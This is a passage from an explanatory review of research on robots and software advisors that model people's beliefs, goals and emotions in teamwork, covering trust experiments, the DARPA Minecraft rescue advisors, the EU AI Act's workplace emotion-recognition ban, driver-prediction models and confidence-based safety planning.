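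The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot significantly higher on moral trust than the 42 who rejected it. This doesn't show that a successful correction builds trust, because people who already trusted robots were probably more likely to accept the correction. Some of the eight mentioned a general faith in technology.

Such a low acceptance rate would change when the workshop robot should speak. The earlier calculation assumed that the worker would always believe it. If she accepts a correction with probability *a*, and *p* is again the probability that she has a false belief, speaking is worthwhile only when:

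20 × *a* × *p* > 3

If she believes it only 16 percent of the time, as in the experiment, *p* must be above 94 percent rather than 15 percent. A real worker would probably listen more often, because she could lift the lid of the bin and check. Participants in the experiment didn't have that option, and the researchers excluded the one person who opened the boxes early.

### Trust in a robot that makes mistakes

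Rossi, Andriella and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, asked whether people forgive a robot's mistakes more easily if it seems to understand minds. At a festival in Barcelona, 123 visitors played a guessing game with a robot and an actor posing as another player. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the study tested reactions to apparent theory of mind, not a working system.

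The robot had to guess when a book came out, and the actor always gave it a false hint. For about half of the visitors, the robot remarked that it thought the actor had meant to mislead it. Separately, the researchers varied whether its guess was right. After the whole game, people rated how reliable the robot was and how much faith they had in it to perform well in new situations, on scales from 1 to 7:

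| Robot | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, guessed right | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Noticed the lie, guessed wrong | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Missed the lie, guessed right | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Missed the lie, guessed wrong | 2.59 | 3.07 |

Noticing the lie raised the reliability rating by 0.77 points on average, while a wrong guess lowered it by 1.52. The two effects on the faith rating were about equal in size. The robot that noticed the lie but guessed wrong averaged 3.75 for reliability, below the 4.50 for the robot that missed the lie but guessed right. This contradicts Rossi and colleagues' conclusion that a robot with theory of mind seemed more reliable, even when it made errors, than a faultless robot without it.

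In the last round, the visitors guessed a date themselves. The robot told all of them that their answer was wrong and invited them to change it. About 76 percent did, including some who had been right. The version of the robot they had met made no significant difference, so the higher ratings did not carry over into what people did. Rossi and colleagues suspect that people had little at stake and were enjoying the novelty.

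Some behavioural evidence points the other way. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruocco and others in which people watched a robot take the Sally test and then decided how many coins to invest in it. They invested more on average in a robot that showed a better grasp of false beliefs, but trust did not change significantly from round to round.

The visitors who gave up a right answer trusted the robot too much. Trust is useful to a team when people take the robot's advice where it is competent and rely on themselves where it isn't. *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people's trust matched a robot's competence. People worked through an online maze with one of three robot characters. One was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one imitated theory of mind. People's trust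 and decisions matched the robot's competence better with the character that imitated theory of mind.

This result is more useful than a higher trust score, and the technical character makes it less likely that people were just responding to an explanation of any kind. But as in Barcelona, the robot only simulated the ability. A real system sometimes gets a person's beliefs wrong, and if it then remarks confidently on what they are thinking, they could trust it too much.

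### Faster play in a memory game

Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024) measured how well people performed with an autonomous robot in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*. At a technology fair, 56 people played a card game on a screen, turning over two cards at a time to find matching pairs. A Furhat robot, which has an animated face, sat beside the screen and gave hints.

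The robot decided how to help in two stages. In the first, it chose how much help to give: none, a card's column, its row, or its exact position. It had learned to make this choice beforehand, through reinforcement learning with a simulated forgetful player. Before the first card of a turn, the robot earned more reward when the player found pairs with little help, so it learned to hold back when someone was doing well.

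In the second stage, the robot chose which card to hint at, and only this stage differed between the two groups. For half of the players, the robot recorded the cards they had turned over. If someone had turned over one shark several times, it inferred that they were looking for the other shark, directed them to it and explained why. For the other half, it picked a card at random for the first hint of a turn and gave no reason. Once a player had turned over the first card, both versions gave a correct hint about its match, but only the version with theory of mind added an explanation.

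| Average result | With theory of mind | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to finish | 55 | 58 |
| Time to finish (seconds) | 159 | 187 |
| Share of hints followed | 92% | 86% |
| Amount of help per move | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Players with the theory-of-mind version finished about 15 percent sooner although they received less help. They also rated the robot higher for recognising, predicting and adapting to their thoughts, but not for social competence in general. The researchers did not measure trust, and following a hint is only indirect evidence of it.

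These gains are less certain than they look. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that they reported about ten comparisons without correcting for the number, and the difference in moves is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the expected direction. They also acknowledge that one robot explained itself more than the other. The comparison robot picked its first hint at random, which is easy to improve on. A robot that always pointed to the match of the card the player had seen most recently might have done as well, without inferring what the player was looking for.

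Angelopoulos and colleagues describe another encouraging result, from a sushi-making task by Buehler and others. People who had missed something recovered much sooner when a robot told them what they needed to know than when it told them nothing. A hidden operator controlled that robot too, and the study again compared the robot's help with silence.

### Software advisors for search-and-rescue teams

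The largest test of artificial theory of mind in teams used software advisors instead of robots. These advisors sent chat messages to people playing the video game Minecraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the four-year programme, called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the researchers collected data from 1,160 games, the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI.

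In the team experiments, three players searched a collapsed building for victims. An advisor had to decide which team needed help, what kind, and when. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task*, describe how their agent, ATOMIC, did this:

1. Before the mission, it received a profile of each player from a survey and from performance in training. The profile covered anxiety, anger, gaming experience, sense of direction and skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes.
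2. It used the profiles to set starting probabilities for hidden qualities of the team, such as coordination and motivation. An anxious player, for instance, lowered its estimate of how well the team would manage stress.
3. During the mission, it updated these probabilities from measures such as how evenly the players shared the talking and how long they had stood idle.
4. It compared the expected benefit of each available message with the cost of distracting the players, using a POMDP.

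ATOMIC could choose from seven messages, each of which it could send only once per mission. For example, it could congratulate a player who had moved a victim, or suggest that someone help a teammate with at least five unanswered requests. The first five teams received different messages, so ATOMIC was adapting to them, but that doesn't show that it chose well. Pynadath and colleagues admit that they guessed a great deal when setting the model's probabilities. They also assumed that no message could harm a team's coordination or motivation, which they call an oversimplification.

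In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) built an agent to identify which player held a false belief. The players could leave numbered markers outside rooms. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim" and marker 2 meant "regular victim". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody knew that the instructions differed.

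The agent watched which victims each player could see and which markers they then placed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts by giving each of the three players a one-in-three chance of having the odd instructions, and the engineer then leaves marker 1 beside a regular victim. A player with the odd instructions would do this 90 percent of the time, and a player with the usual instructions would do it by mistake 10 percent of the time. The probability that the engineer has the odd instructions rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82 percent. The real agent also estimated which marker meaning the team had adopted, because a player might go along with the others.

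In tests on 52 missions, the agent identified the right player 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. On 12 further missions, it scored only 41 percent and human observers scored 33 percent, a difference of one mission. The agent often failed when players hardly used the markers or gave them a meaning of their own, such as "rubble here". It also knew in advance that exactly one person was wrong and what the mistake was, which a workplace robot would not know. The agent only watched, so the study doesn't show whether telling the player about the mistake would have raised the team's score.

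In the programme's third experiment, advisors from six research groups did intervene. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the advisors' messages by content in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*. About 30 percent were encouragement, and 14 percent mainly attributed a mental state or need to someone, for example by telling a player that they seemed to need help.

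Teams that received more messages of this second kind had lower scores (a correlation of −0.29) and rescued fewer critically injured victims (−0.24). Williams and colleagues suggest that the remarks may have been redundant or may have interfered with the players' own understanding of one another. But poor performance could also have prompted the messages, since an advisor has more reasons to tell a struggling team that someone needs help. The share of a team's messages that attributed mental states had almost no relationship with its score (−0.08), which makes it harder to attribute the lower scores to the remarks themselves. Teams that received more messages of all kinds rescued victims slightly sooner after finding them.

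The evidence on whether the advisors raised scores overall is mixed. Pynadath and colleagues saw no significant improvement in the early data even with a human advisor, which suggests that the teams had little use for advice or that good advice is hard to give in this game. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* later reported some evidence that the agents improved team performance, but also that the way they advised and motivated people had some negative outcomes. None of these comparisons separates the effect of reasoning about minds from the effect of other useful advice, such as a reminder of how many victims still need moving.

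### Apologies that respond to emotion

A robot can also try to infer how its coworker feels. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, May 2026) describes a service robot that adapted its apologies to people's emotions. Forty people assembled bags of sweets from items that the robot brought them. In the first round, the robot made no mistakes. In two later rounds, it stopped too far away and delivered the items again with an apology.

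In one of these rounds, the robot always gave the same apology. In the other, a vision-language model described the person's emotion from a short video of their reaction, and the robot reworded its apology to match. For example, it complimented one participant on her laugh and gave a more serious apology to someone who had frowned with crossed arms.

Thirty-one of the 40 people preferred the adapted apology, but the interviewers called it the "emotion-aware" apology when they asked, which may have swayed some of them. Trust was lower after both kinds of failure than after the successful delivery, with no significant difference between the two apologies. There was also no clear difference in how likeable or intelligent the robot seemed, or in how smoothly people felt the work had gone. The researchers did not measure task speed or errors.

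In interviews, people said their preference depended on how sincere the robot sounded, and that they distrusted it because it failed to deliver. This fits the Barcelona ratings, in which a wrong guess also did a lot of damage. A few participants, especially those with experience of robots, disliked the apologies, and one called the repeated apology very disrespectful.

The model was also better at describing how people looked than how they felt. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, its descriptions scored 0.86 when compared with outside observers' descriptions in an earlier test, but 0.69 when compared with participants' own reports of their feelings. The tasks differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. If a coworker is frowning because she is concentrating, a robot that apologises for annoying her would interrupt her needlessly.

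### What European law forbids

An employer in the European Union could not freely use such a robot among its staff, because Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's introductory text gives happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects a tired driver is not inferring an emotion. A system may also detect an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, if it doesn't infer an emotion from it.

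The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving, so a program that judges the mood of a written message falls outside it. The Commission also interprets the safety exception narrowly. An employer can't use it to justify monitoring stress levels in general or looking for signs of burnout.

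Hong and colleagues' robot infers emotions from video of people's faces and bodies to improve an apology. That is neither a medical nor a safety purpose, so using the robot on employees would probably break the ban. In a 2017 design by Görür and colleagues, a robot estimates whether a person approves of its help. It could break the ban too if it judged annoyance from the worker's face, but it can stop helping when the worker says "No, thanks" without inferring any emotion.

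The ban does not cover a robot that infers beliefs or goals, such as "she thinks the bracket is in bin A" or "she is going for the screws", because these are not emotions. Other parts of the Act may still apply. It defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and classes such systems as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet extra requirements. A robot that infers a worker's goal from her gaze might fall under this definition, while one that only records who was in the room when the bracket moved probably would not. The high-risk list also includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, which could cover a robot that uses each worker's record of success to decide who lifts the next casing.

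### From short studies to a workplace

The people in these studies had no job to do with the robot the next day, and most spent only a few minutes with it:

| Study | People | Setting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 110 | Online | About 10 minutes in all |
| Hellou and colleagues | 98 | University | One short task |
| Rossi and colleagues | 123 | Festival | About 10 minutes of play |
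| Andriella and colleagues | 56 | Technology fair | About 3 minutes of play |
| Hong and colleagues | 40 | Laboratory | Three short rounds |

The short duration matters most for trust. Pepper's partners had no record of its past corrections, but a coworker would soon have one. If she judged the robot with the same formula it uses for her success rate, and nine of its first ten corrections proved right, she would expect the next one to be right 83 percent of the time. If the first two were wrong, she would expect only 25 percent, and she might stop listening before the robot had a chance to improve. The 16 percent acceptance rate is therefore a poor forecast for a workplace, where acceptance could be higher or lower.

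Experience with robots may also matter. In Barcelona, 81 percent of the visitors had little or none, so they may have judged the robot more favorably because it was new to them. In the online study, 73 percent had some experience, but the robot was simulated, so they could not judge how well a physical one would see or move. Workers who use the same machine every day would know its faults, and Hong and colleagues' more experienced participants were among the hardest to please.

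The tasks also left out much of what makes workers differ. Finding a coloured ball or a pair of cards requires no trade skills, so the studies could not include experienced workers who rightly reject a correction. Mistakes in the studies made people lose a few points or seconds, whereas bad advice beside a heavy machine could injure someone, and people may be much less willing to follow a robot there.

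The results justify trying out a robot that tells workers about changes they have missed and how it knows, but they are not enough to predict how much time it would save over a shift or whether people would still listen to it after a month. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same workers for weeks, record errors and unnecessary interruptions as well as ratings, and compare it with a robot that announces every change to everyone.

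## How accurate must the robot's model be, and when is none needed?

Most of the robots described so far assume that a worker has a goal and picks sensible ways of reaching it. A designer can drop that assumption and train a program on recordings to predict what people do in each situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws the same contrast between imitation learning, which fits a rule that predicts actions from observations, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences behind people's actions.

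A goal-based program works better than one that learned from data when someone rearranges the workshop, but the one that learned from data can capture workers' habits that no designer would have thought to write down, such as tending to turn left when leaving the storeroom.

### A driving test with simulated people

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches, along with a third in which the robot makes no predictions about the person. In their simulation, a self-driving car starts in the middle of three lanes. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver approaches from behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of her, because she will slow down to make room. If it waits for her to pass, it loses time.

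- **Theory of mind.** The robot assumes that the driver weighs up a known list of concerns, such as making progress, keeping to her lane and avoiding other cars. It learns the weights from recorded driving. For each plan it considers, it then works out her best response.
- **Black box.** A neural network learns to predict the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The robot plans with these predictions in the same way.
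- **Model-free.** The robot learns by trial and error what to do itself.

In the first method, the driver's score for an action is a weighted sum, where each *φ* measures one concern and each *θ* is its weight:

score = *θ*₁*φ*₁ + *θ*₂*φ*₂ + …

The researchers initially trained the first two methods on recordings of the driver alone on the road. This was enough for the theory-of-mind robot to merge in front of her, because it assumed that she wanted to avoid collisions and would slow down if it moved over. The recordings didn't show her reacting to another car, so the black-box robot predicted that she would not slow down, and it let her pass.

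More data did not necessarily help the black-box robot. Recordings of the human driver near a car moving at constant speed made no difference. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either, because it never tried to merge and so never saw her make room. It matched the theory-of-mind robot only when the researchers added recordings of the ideal manoeuvre, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and still performed far worse.

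These were the best possible conditions for theory of mind, because the simulated driver had exactly the concerns on the robot's list and knew the robot's plan in advance, as the robot assumed.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. For example, one version had blind spots, and another planned only one step ahead. A third panicked and stopped when a car came close behind her. A fourth, "aggressive" version tried to stay in front of the robot.

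The theory-of-mind robot generally did better at first, and the black-box robot caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. The theory-of-mind robot's advantage came from two errors that cancelled out, not from better predictions. It expected the aggressive driver to slow down more than she did, so it merged in front of her. The merge was a mistake over the short distance the robot could plan ahead, but it helped over the whole drive. This result is therefore a poor reason to trust the robot to merge in front of aggressive drivers.

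The researchers also tested robots trained with the original driver on the altered drivers. Theory of mind tended to carry over better, especially to slower drivers, who made merging easier.

Swamy and colleagues expect the black-box method to perform best in general once it has enough of the right data. They also found that how much a good prediction helps depends on the task. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind the driver to get her to move aside, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

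### Real drivers on unfamiliar roads

Later work used recordings of real traffic. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, trained a neural network and a goal-based predictor on the same data. They then tested both in familiar conditions and after a deliberate change. These are the average errors in metres:

| What changed | Network, familiar | Goal-based, familiar | Network, changed | Goal-based, changed |
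|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits from a roundabout | 0.53 | 0.72 | 2.96 | 0.80 |
| The whole map | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Noise in the position data | 0.36 | 0.82 | 7.09 | 1.04 |

The network was more accurate than the goal-based predictor in all three familiar settings and much less accurate after all three changes. When the exits were new, it sometimes predicted that cars would swerve towards the exit used in training, or drive through obstacles. The goal-based predictor followed the marked route even when the marking was wrong, and it did not account for things that real drivers care about.

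Both predictors were simple, and a newer network would probably make smaller errors, but Sun and colleagues doubt that better networks will remove the problem of unfamiliar situations. A factory robot would face this problem whenever someone changed the layout or a new worker arrived with different habits. Sun and colleagues also measured only the predictions, and a smaller error doesn't always make the robot behave better.

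Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found a similar gap in training. They built eight models of drivers and six of a person handing over an object, trained a robot with each, and tested every robot against all the models for its task. No measure of how closely a model resembled real people consistently predicted which model would be the best training partner. The neural-network drivers crashed in 45 to 63 percent of simulated runs, yet robots trained among them generally coped well with sensible drivers too. Drivers that moved at random crashed even more and were poor training partners, so difficulty seems to help only if the behaviour still has some structure. All the people in these tests were simulated, and the study concerns training a robot beforehand rather than judging what one worker believes.

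### Partner models that nobody programmed

A robot that learns from experience may come to represent its partner even if nobody tells it to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained software agents to make soup with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served the soup. The agents had memory but were rewarded only for the team's soup.

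The researchers then tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a simple statistical test. This worked best for agents that had trained with many partners and could decide which task the partner did. Agents that had trained with as many partners but couldn't assign tasks stored much less about them. In another test, the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, and the agent reassigned the work.

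This suggests that a robot benefits most from estimating its partners' abilities when it can influence how tasks are divided. The partners were programs with fixed speeds, and the agents learned about their partners' abilities, not their beliefs.

### Which errors matter

People are too complicated to model completely, so a designer has to decide what to leave out. In *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a model should be most accurate about whatever most affects the success of the interaction. By success they mean safety, performance and the person's satisfaction.

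Two kitchen tasks call for different models of the person. When a robot and a person make tea together, the person has to understand the robot's movements quickly, so the robot benefits from a model of how the person interprets them. It doesn't need a model of how the person's arms move, because the person can handle the cups however they like. When the robot hands over dishes from a rack, however, the person's arm movements matter a great deal.

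Markkula and Dogar suggest finding out what matters in a new task by asking how far one could simplify an aspect of human behaviour before the outcome changed noticeably. A simulated driver who only follows the car in front can be quite crude, as long as speeds and distances stay within normal ranges. A driver who merges also has to signal, respond to other drivers' signals and keep to a consistent goal. Even the simple driver should sometimes brake late, or a robot car that learns from it will not be defensive enough. These requirements are only hypotheses until someone tests them. A network trained on data also needs such tests, because good average accuracy does not show whether it is accurate about the behaviour that matters for the task.

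The bracket example shows that some errors in the robot's estimate can matter much more than others. With a three-second warning and 20 seconds at stake, the threshold for speaking was 15 percent. If the true chance is 58 percent and the robot estimates 30, it still speaks, as it should, and the error loses no time. If the true chance is 10 percent and the robot estimates 20, it speaks needlessly and wastes an average of one second. If the true chance is 50 percent and the robot estimates 10, it stays silent and wastes an average of seven seconds. For this decision, the estimate only needs to fall on the right side of the threshold.

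### Predicting a partner who is also learning

Predictions matter more when two people have to choose at the same time without talking. The guards in the warehouse had this problem and could collide if each tried to predict the other. In game theory, level-k reasoning describes such cases by how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player picks the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 player.

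Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, expected teams to do best with complementary levels, such as one and two. They combined the levels with instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar experiences. Each memory records a situation, a choice and its result. The value of an option is a weighted average of the remembered results:

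*V* = *P*₁*u*₁ + *P*₂*u*₂ + …

Here each *u* is a result and each *P* is its weight. The weights come from memory activation, much as in ACT-R, so recent and similar experiences count for more. If one visit to such a room saved 50 people, with a weight of 0.7, and another saved 30, with a weight of 0.3, the room's value is 44. The level-1 agent in this study learns which rooms give good results and ignores its partner. The level-2 agent predicts where a level-1 partner will go and chooses the best room based on that prediction.

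In the task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. On their own, they can rescue this many people:

firefighter: 40 − fire − 0.05 × distance

medic: 70 − 5 × fire − 0.1 × distance

If they choose the same room, the firefighter holds back the flames and the medic's 5 becomes a 1. Suppose both rooms have a fire of 8 and a distance of 100 (invented values). Working apart, they rescue 27 and 20 people, or 47 in all. Together they could rescue 79, but only if the room holds that many. They should therefore go together if each room holds 75 people but split up if each holds 40, in which case each needs to know where the other is going.

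In simulations, pairs with complementary levels did best, mainly when the partners had to split up. The experiment with people did not confirm this. The 194 participants whose results were analysed could not see their partner's choices, so they had little basis for predicting them. On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), teams with a level-2 agent averaged 0.64 and teams with a level-1 agent 0.65. A random partner gave 0.54 and an optimal one 0.86, so both kinds of team could have scored much higher.

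The likely reason is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. With standard settings, its model of the partner matched at most 65 percent of people's choices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two rooms. In the 40-person example, a partner who guesses saves 43.5 people on average, and one who always predicts correctly saves 47. A partner with 65 percent accuracy would save 44.6, which is less than a third of the possible gain over guessing.

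When the researchers fitted the settings to each person, the model matched 80 percent of choices by the fifth of 30 trial blocks. Pairing people's recorded choices with fitted level-2 agents improved the results when the partners had to split up. But the fitting used choices that a new teammate would not yet have seen, and recorded players can't react to a partner who behaves differently. People may also have reasoned about their partner even though they couldn't see the partner's choices.

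### Coordination from a shared plan

The rescuers had to guess because they couldn't talk. If people say what they are doing, a robot can coordinate well without inferring any beliefs. Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, tested this with a mobile robot called Nexi. A person built three structures from blocks, and either partner could fetch the bags of parts. Chaski, the program that chose the robot's actions, used:

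- a shared plan that listed the steps, their order and the deadlines
- who could do each step and how long it might take, such as 15 to 30 seconds for the person to fetch a bag and 65 to 120 for the robot
- spoken updates whenever either partner started or finished a step
- a preference for schedules that kept the person from waiting

Nobody assigned the bags in advance. Chaski prepared a compact description of all workable schedules before the task began, so the robot could choose its next step quickly after each update.

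Eight people worked with Chaski, and eight others told the robot which bag to fetch each time. Idle time averaged 6 seconds with Chaski and 44 with commands, a reduction of about 85 percent. The 38 seconds saved were a small part of a task that took 11 to 15 minutes. Teams with Chaski finished 7 to 12 percent sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. People who worked with Chaski also rated the robot as more trustworthy, the only one of 17 statements on which the groups differed significantly.

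One participant praised Nexi for understanding what needed to be done. The plan and the updates it received were enough for the robot to give that impression, even though it had no model of anyone's understanding.

Within the limits in the plan, Chaski could handle workers who chose a different order or worked at a different speed, but not workers who changed their minds in the middle of a step, which the rules of the experiment forbade. It also could not infer what workers intended or represent their mistakes, such as forgetting to report a finished step, reporting the wrong one or believing that a bag held different parts. Its assumptions would also fail if a sore shoulder made fetching a bag take two minutes. The study compared Chaski only with a robot that waited for orders, so it doesn't show whether a belief model would have saved more time.

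Recent robots can learn some coordination directly from demonstrations. *HABIT*, a 2026 paper, presents recordings of robots working around people. It reports that two robot-control models had fewer collisions and missed fewer gestures when trained on these recordings than when trained on recordings of robots alone. A camera can record a worker's gestures but not what she has forgotten.

### The case against inferring mental states

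Jung goes further, arguing that inferring hidden states is the wrong foundation for most social interaction. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* attributes three assumptions to the usual approach and offers an alternative to each.

The first is that behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden state that causes it, so an observer must infer that state. Jung replies that people often act as they do because the situation calls for it. Someone who says "thank you" after a kind gesture is giving the expected response, whatever they feel. A robot should therefore predict which action would plausibly come next, without inferring an emotion or intention.

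Jung disputes another assumption, that understanding requires inference by an observer. The child in the false-belief task, for example, watches Sally but never talks to her. Jung draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people make sense of each other turn by turn, and argues that people come to understand each other by taking part in an interaction. On this view, a robot needs to be good at entering an interaction, keeping it going and repairing it when something goes wrong.

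Jung rejects the remaining assumption, that behaviour and its context already contain the meaning. On this view, a raised hand is only a potential greeting until somebody responds to it as one. A robot should likewise treat its own actions as guesses about what is going on, watch how the person responds, and correct itself if the response is not what it expected.

Jung's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and its examples are open to dispute. Jung cites Sadigh and colleagues' self-driving car as a system that models interaction instead of internal states. Sun and colleagues list the same work among methods that learn people's goals and preferences and plan from them. Jung also points to language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting what comes next, though researchers disagree about whether these models represent beliefs internally. Jung accepts that theory of mind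 suits some situations and has led to major advances in robotics.

### Both approaches on patrol

The best reply to Jung is that a person's movements may not reveal a false belief or a forgotten order. The example of the patrolling worker who should be going west shows the extent to which this reply holds.

When she turns south, a robot built on Jung's principles might stop at the western corridor and say "West?". Her response can help it distinguish between explanations that fit her movements equally well. If she comes back, the problem is solved and the robot doesn't need to work out the cause. If she looks puzzled, it can give her the whole order. If she says she is fetching her torch, it can go ahead alone.

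Under the invented scores used earlier, asking was the best choice after her first turn south. It is also the best choice for the colleague who rarely forgets, so a robot that asks whenever someone leaves the plan would treat both correctly without a model of memory. Once she had passed the last corridor west, a reminder was better, and asking would score 1.6 points lower.

Now suppose that she remembers the order and is walking west, but the robot has just heard that part of the floor there has collapsed. She missed the news because she was out of radio range. Her movements match the plan, so the robot has nothing to ask about or repair until she reaches the hole. To warn her in time, it must either know that she hasn't heard or announce every hazard to everyone. Announcing everything would work for one collapsed floor but would become a nuisance with dozens of minor changes per shift.

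A record of beliefs is therefore most useful when a mistake can't be seen until it does harm and there is too much new information to announce all of it. Jung's approach is better suited to passing a heavy casing from hand to hand, because the two workers can see and feel what the other is doing, and a record of what each believes would add little.

### Noticing that the model has failed

Any model a robot uses will sometimes be wrong about someone. To guard against this, the robot can keep several hypotheses about the person and plan for all those that remain likely. It can also track how well its model has been predicting and rely on it less when it fails.

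*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that flies near a person and considers several places the person might be walking to. The drone also uses *β*, the parameter in the goal-inference formula that sets how reliably the model expects people to choose good actions, as a measure of confidence in its own model. If the person does something the model considers unlikely, the drone assigns more probability to a low *β*, and its predictions spread out. It then rejects any path on which it estimates more than a 1 percent chance of a collision at any moment.

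In a simplified version for the workshop, the robot thinks the worker is heading for bin A, and *β* is either 1 or 0. It starts out 90 percent sure that its model is sound. At *β* = 1, she would step towards bin A 88 percent of the time, and at *β* = 0 she is equally likely to go either way. Instead, she keeps walking away from it:

| Steps away from bin A | Confidence in the model | Predicted chance that her next step is towards A |
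|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% |
| 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 2 | 34% | 63% |
| 3 | 11% | 54% |

After three steps, the robot still has not identified why the worker is walking that way. Its predictions are little better than a coin toss, so it should leave room on both sides of her.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone that adjusted its confidence in its model of the person. When people stepped around spilled coffee that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence. When people walked to an unlisted destination, all three drones kept a similar distance, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner. When the model was right, adapting didn't make the drone perform worse. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, though the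 researchers also flew a real one around a person.

Such a robot needs time to notice its mistake. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) gives a way to calculate how long this takes from different starting positions. It also notes that the robot has to stay further from people once its predictions spread out. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses just two confidence levels and lets the designer choose how wide a range of actions the robot should guard against at the lower one.

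Sun and colleagues measured the delay's effect on their hybrid predictor, which uses the neural network by default and switches to the goal-based predictor when the network seems to be failing. It identified every failure after watching a driver for 30 steps, but each prediction covered only 30 steps, so by then the movement was over. With five steps, it was right 89 percent of the time on the new roundabout exits. A separate program that checked for implausible predictions, such as a car leaving the road, was right 85 percent of the time without waiting, and it reduced the average error there from 2.96 metres to 0.68. Switching when five networks' predictions differed worked less well, because the networks often made the same wrong prediction. Sun and colleagues recommend watching the driver as a backup to a faster check.

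### Asking, and falling back on caution

A robot that can ask the worker a question can manage with a rough model. In the patrol example, asking is the best choice whenever the chance that the worker has forgotten is between 12.5 and 75 percent. The robot would ask whether it estimated that chance at 20 percent or 70 percent, so its estimate can be far off and still lead to the best choice.

The wording of the robot's question matters if a worker may have a false belief. A worker who is wrong about where a bracket is will say yes if the robot asks whether she knows where it is, but her answer will reveal the mistake if the robot asks where she is going to look.

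The experiment with cups and bottles by Nikolaidis and colleagues included a form of asking, and the policy that allowed for partial learning had a somewhat larger lead when the robot received people's answers. But the experiment was designed to compare policies, not to measure how much a question helps or how soon people tire of questions.

If the robot can't ask, or can't wait for an answer, it can choose an action that does little harm under any of the likely explanations. Fisac and colleagues' drone does this by giving people more room. A robot can also commit to fewer actions at a time. *Learning to Assist* (2026) studied robots that learn from demonstrations and sometimes start their part of a job too early. It tested two remedies with 16 people, which were having the robot carry out fewer actions before looking again and steering its choice of actions.

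People can act as a safeguard too, if the robot lets them. In Huang and colleagues' wire-connector study, one participant valued being able to step in and fix a failed assembly, and the researchers say that being able to intervene accounted for much of the trust in the robots that allowed it.

The cautious action depends on the job. A drone can hover and a robot arm can usually pause, but a robot that suddenly stops while helping someone carry a table may make that person stumble. It would be safer for the robot to slow down, say that it is unsure and keep supporting its end until they can put the table down.
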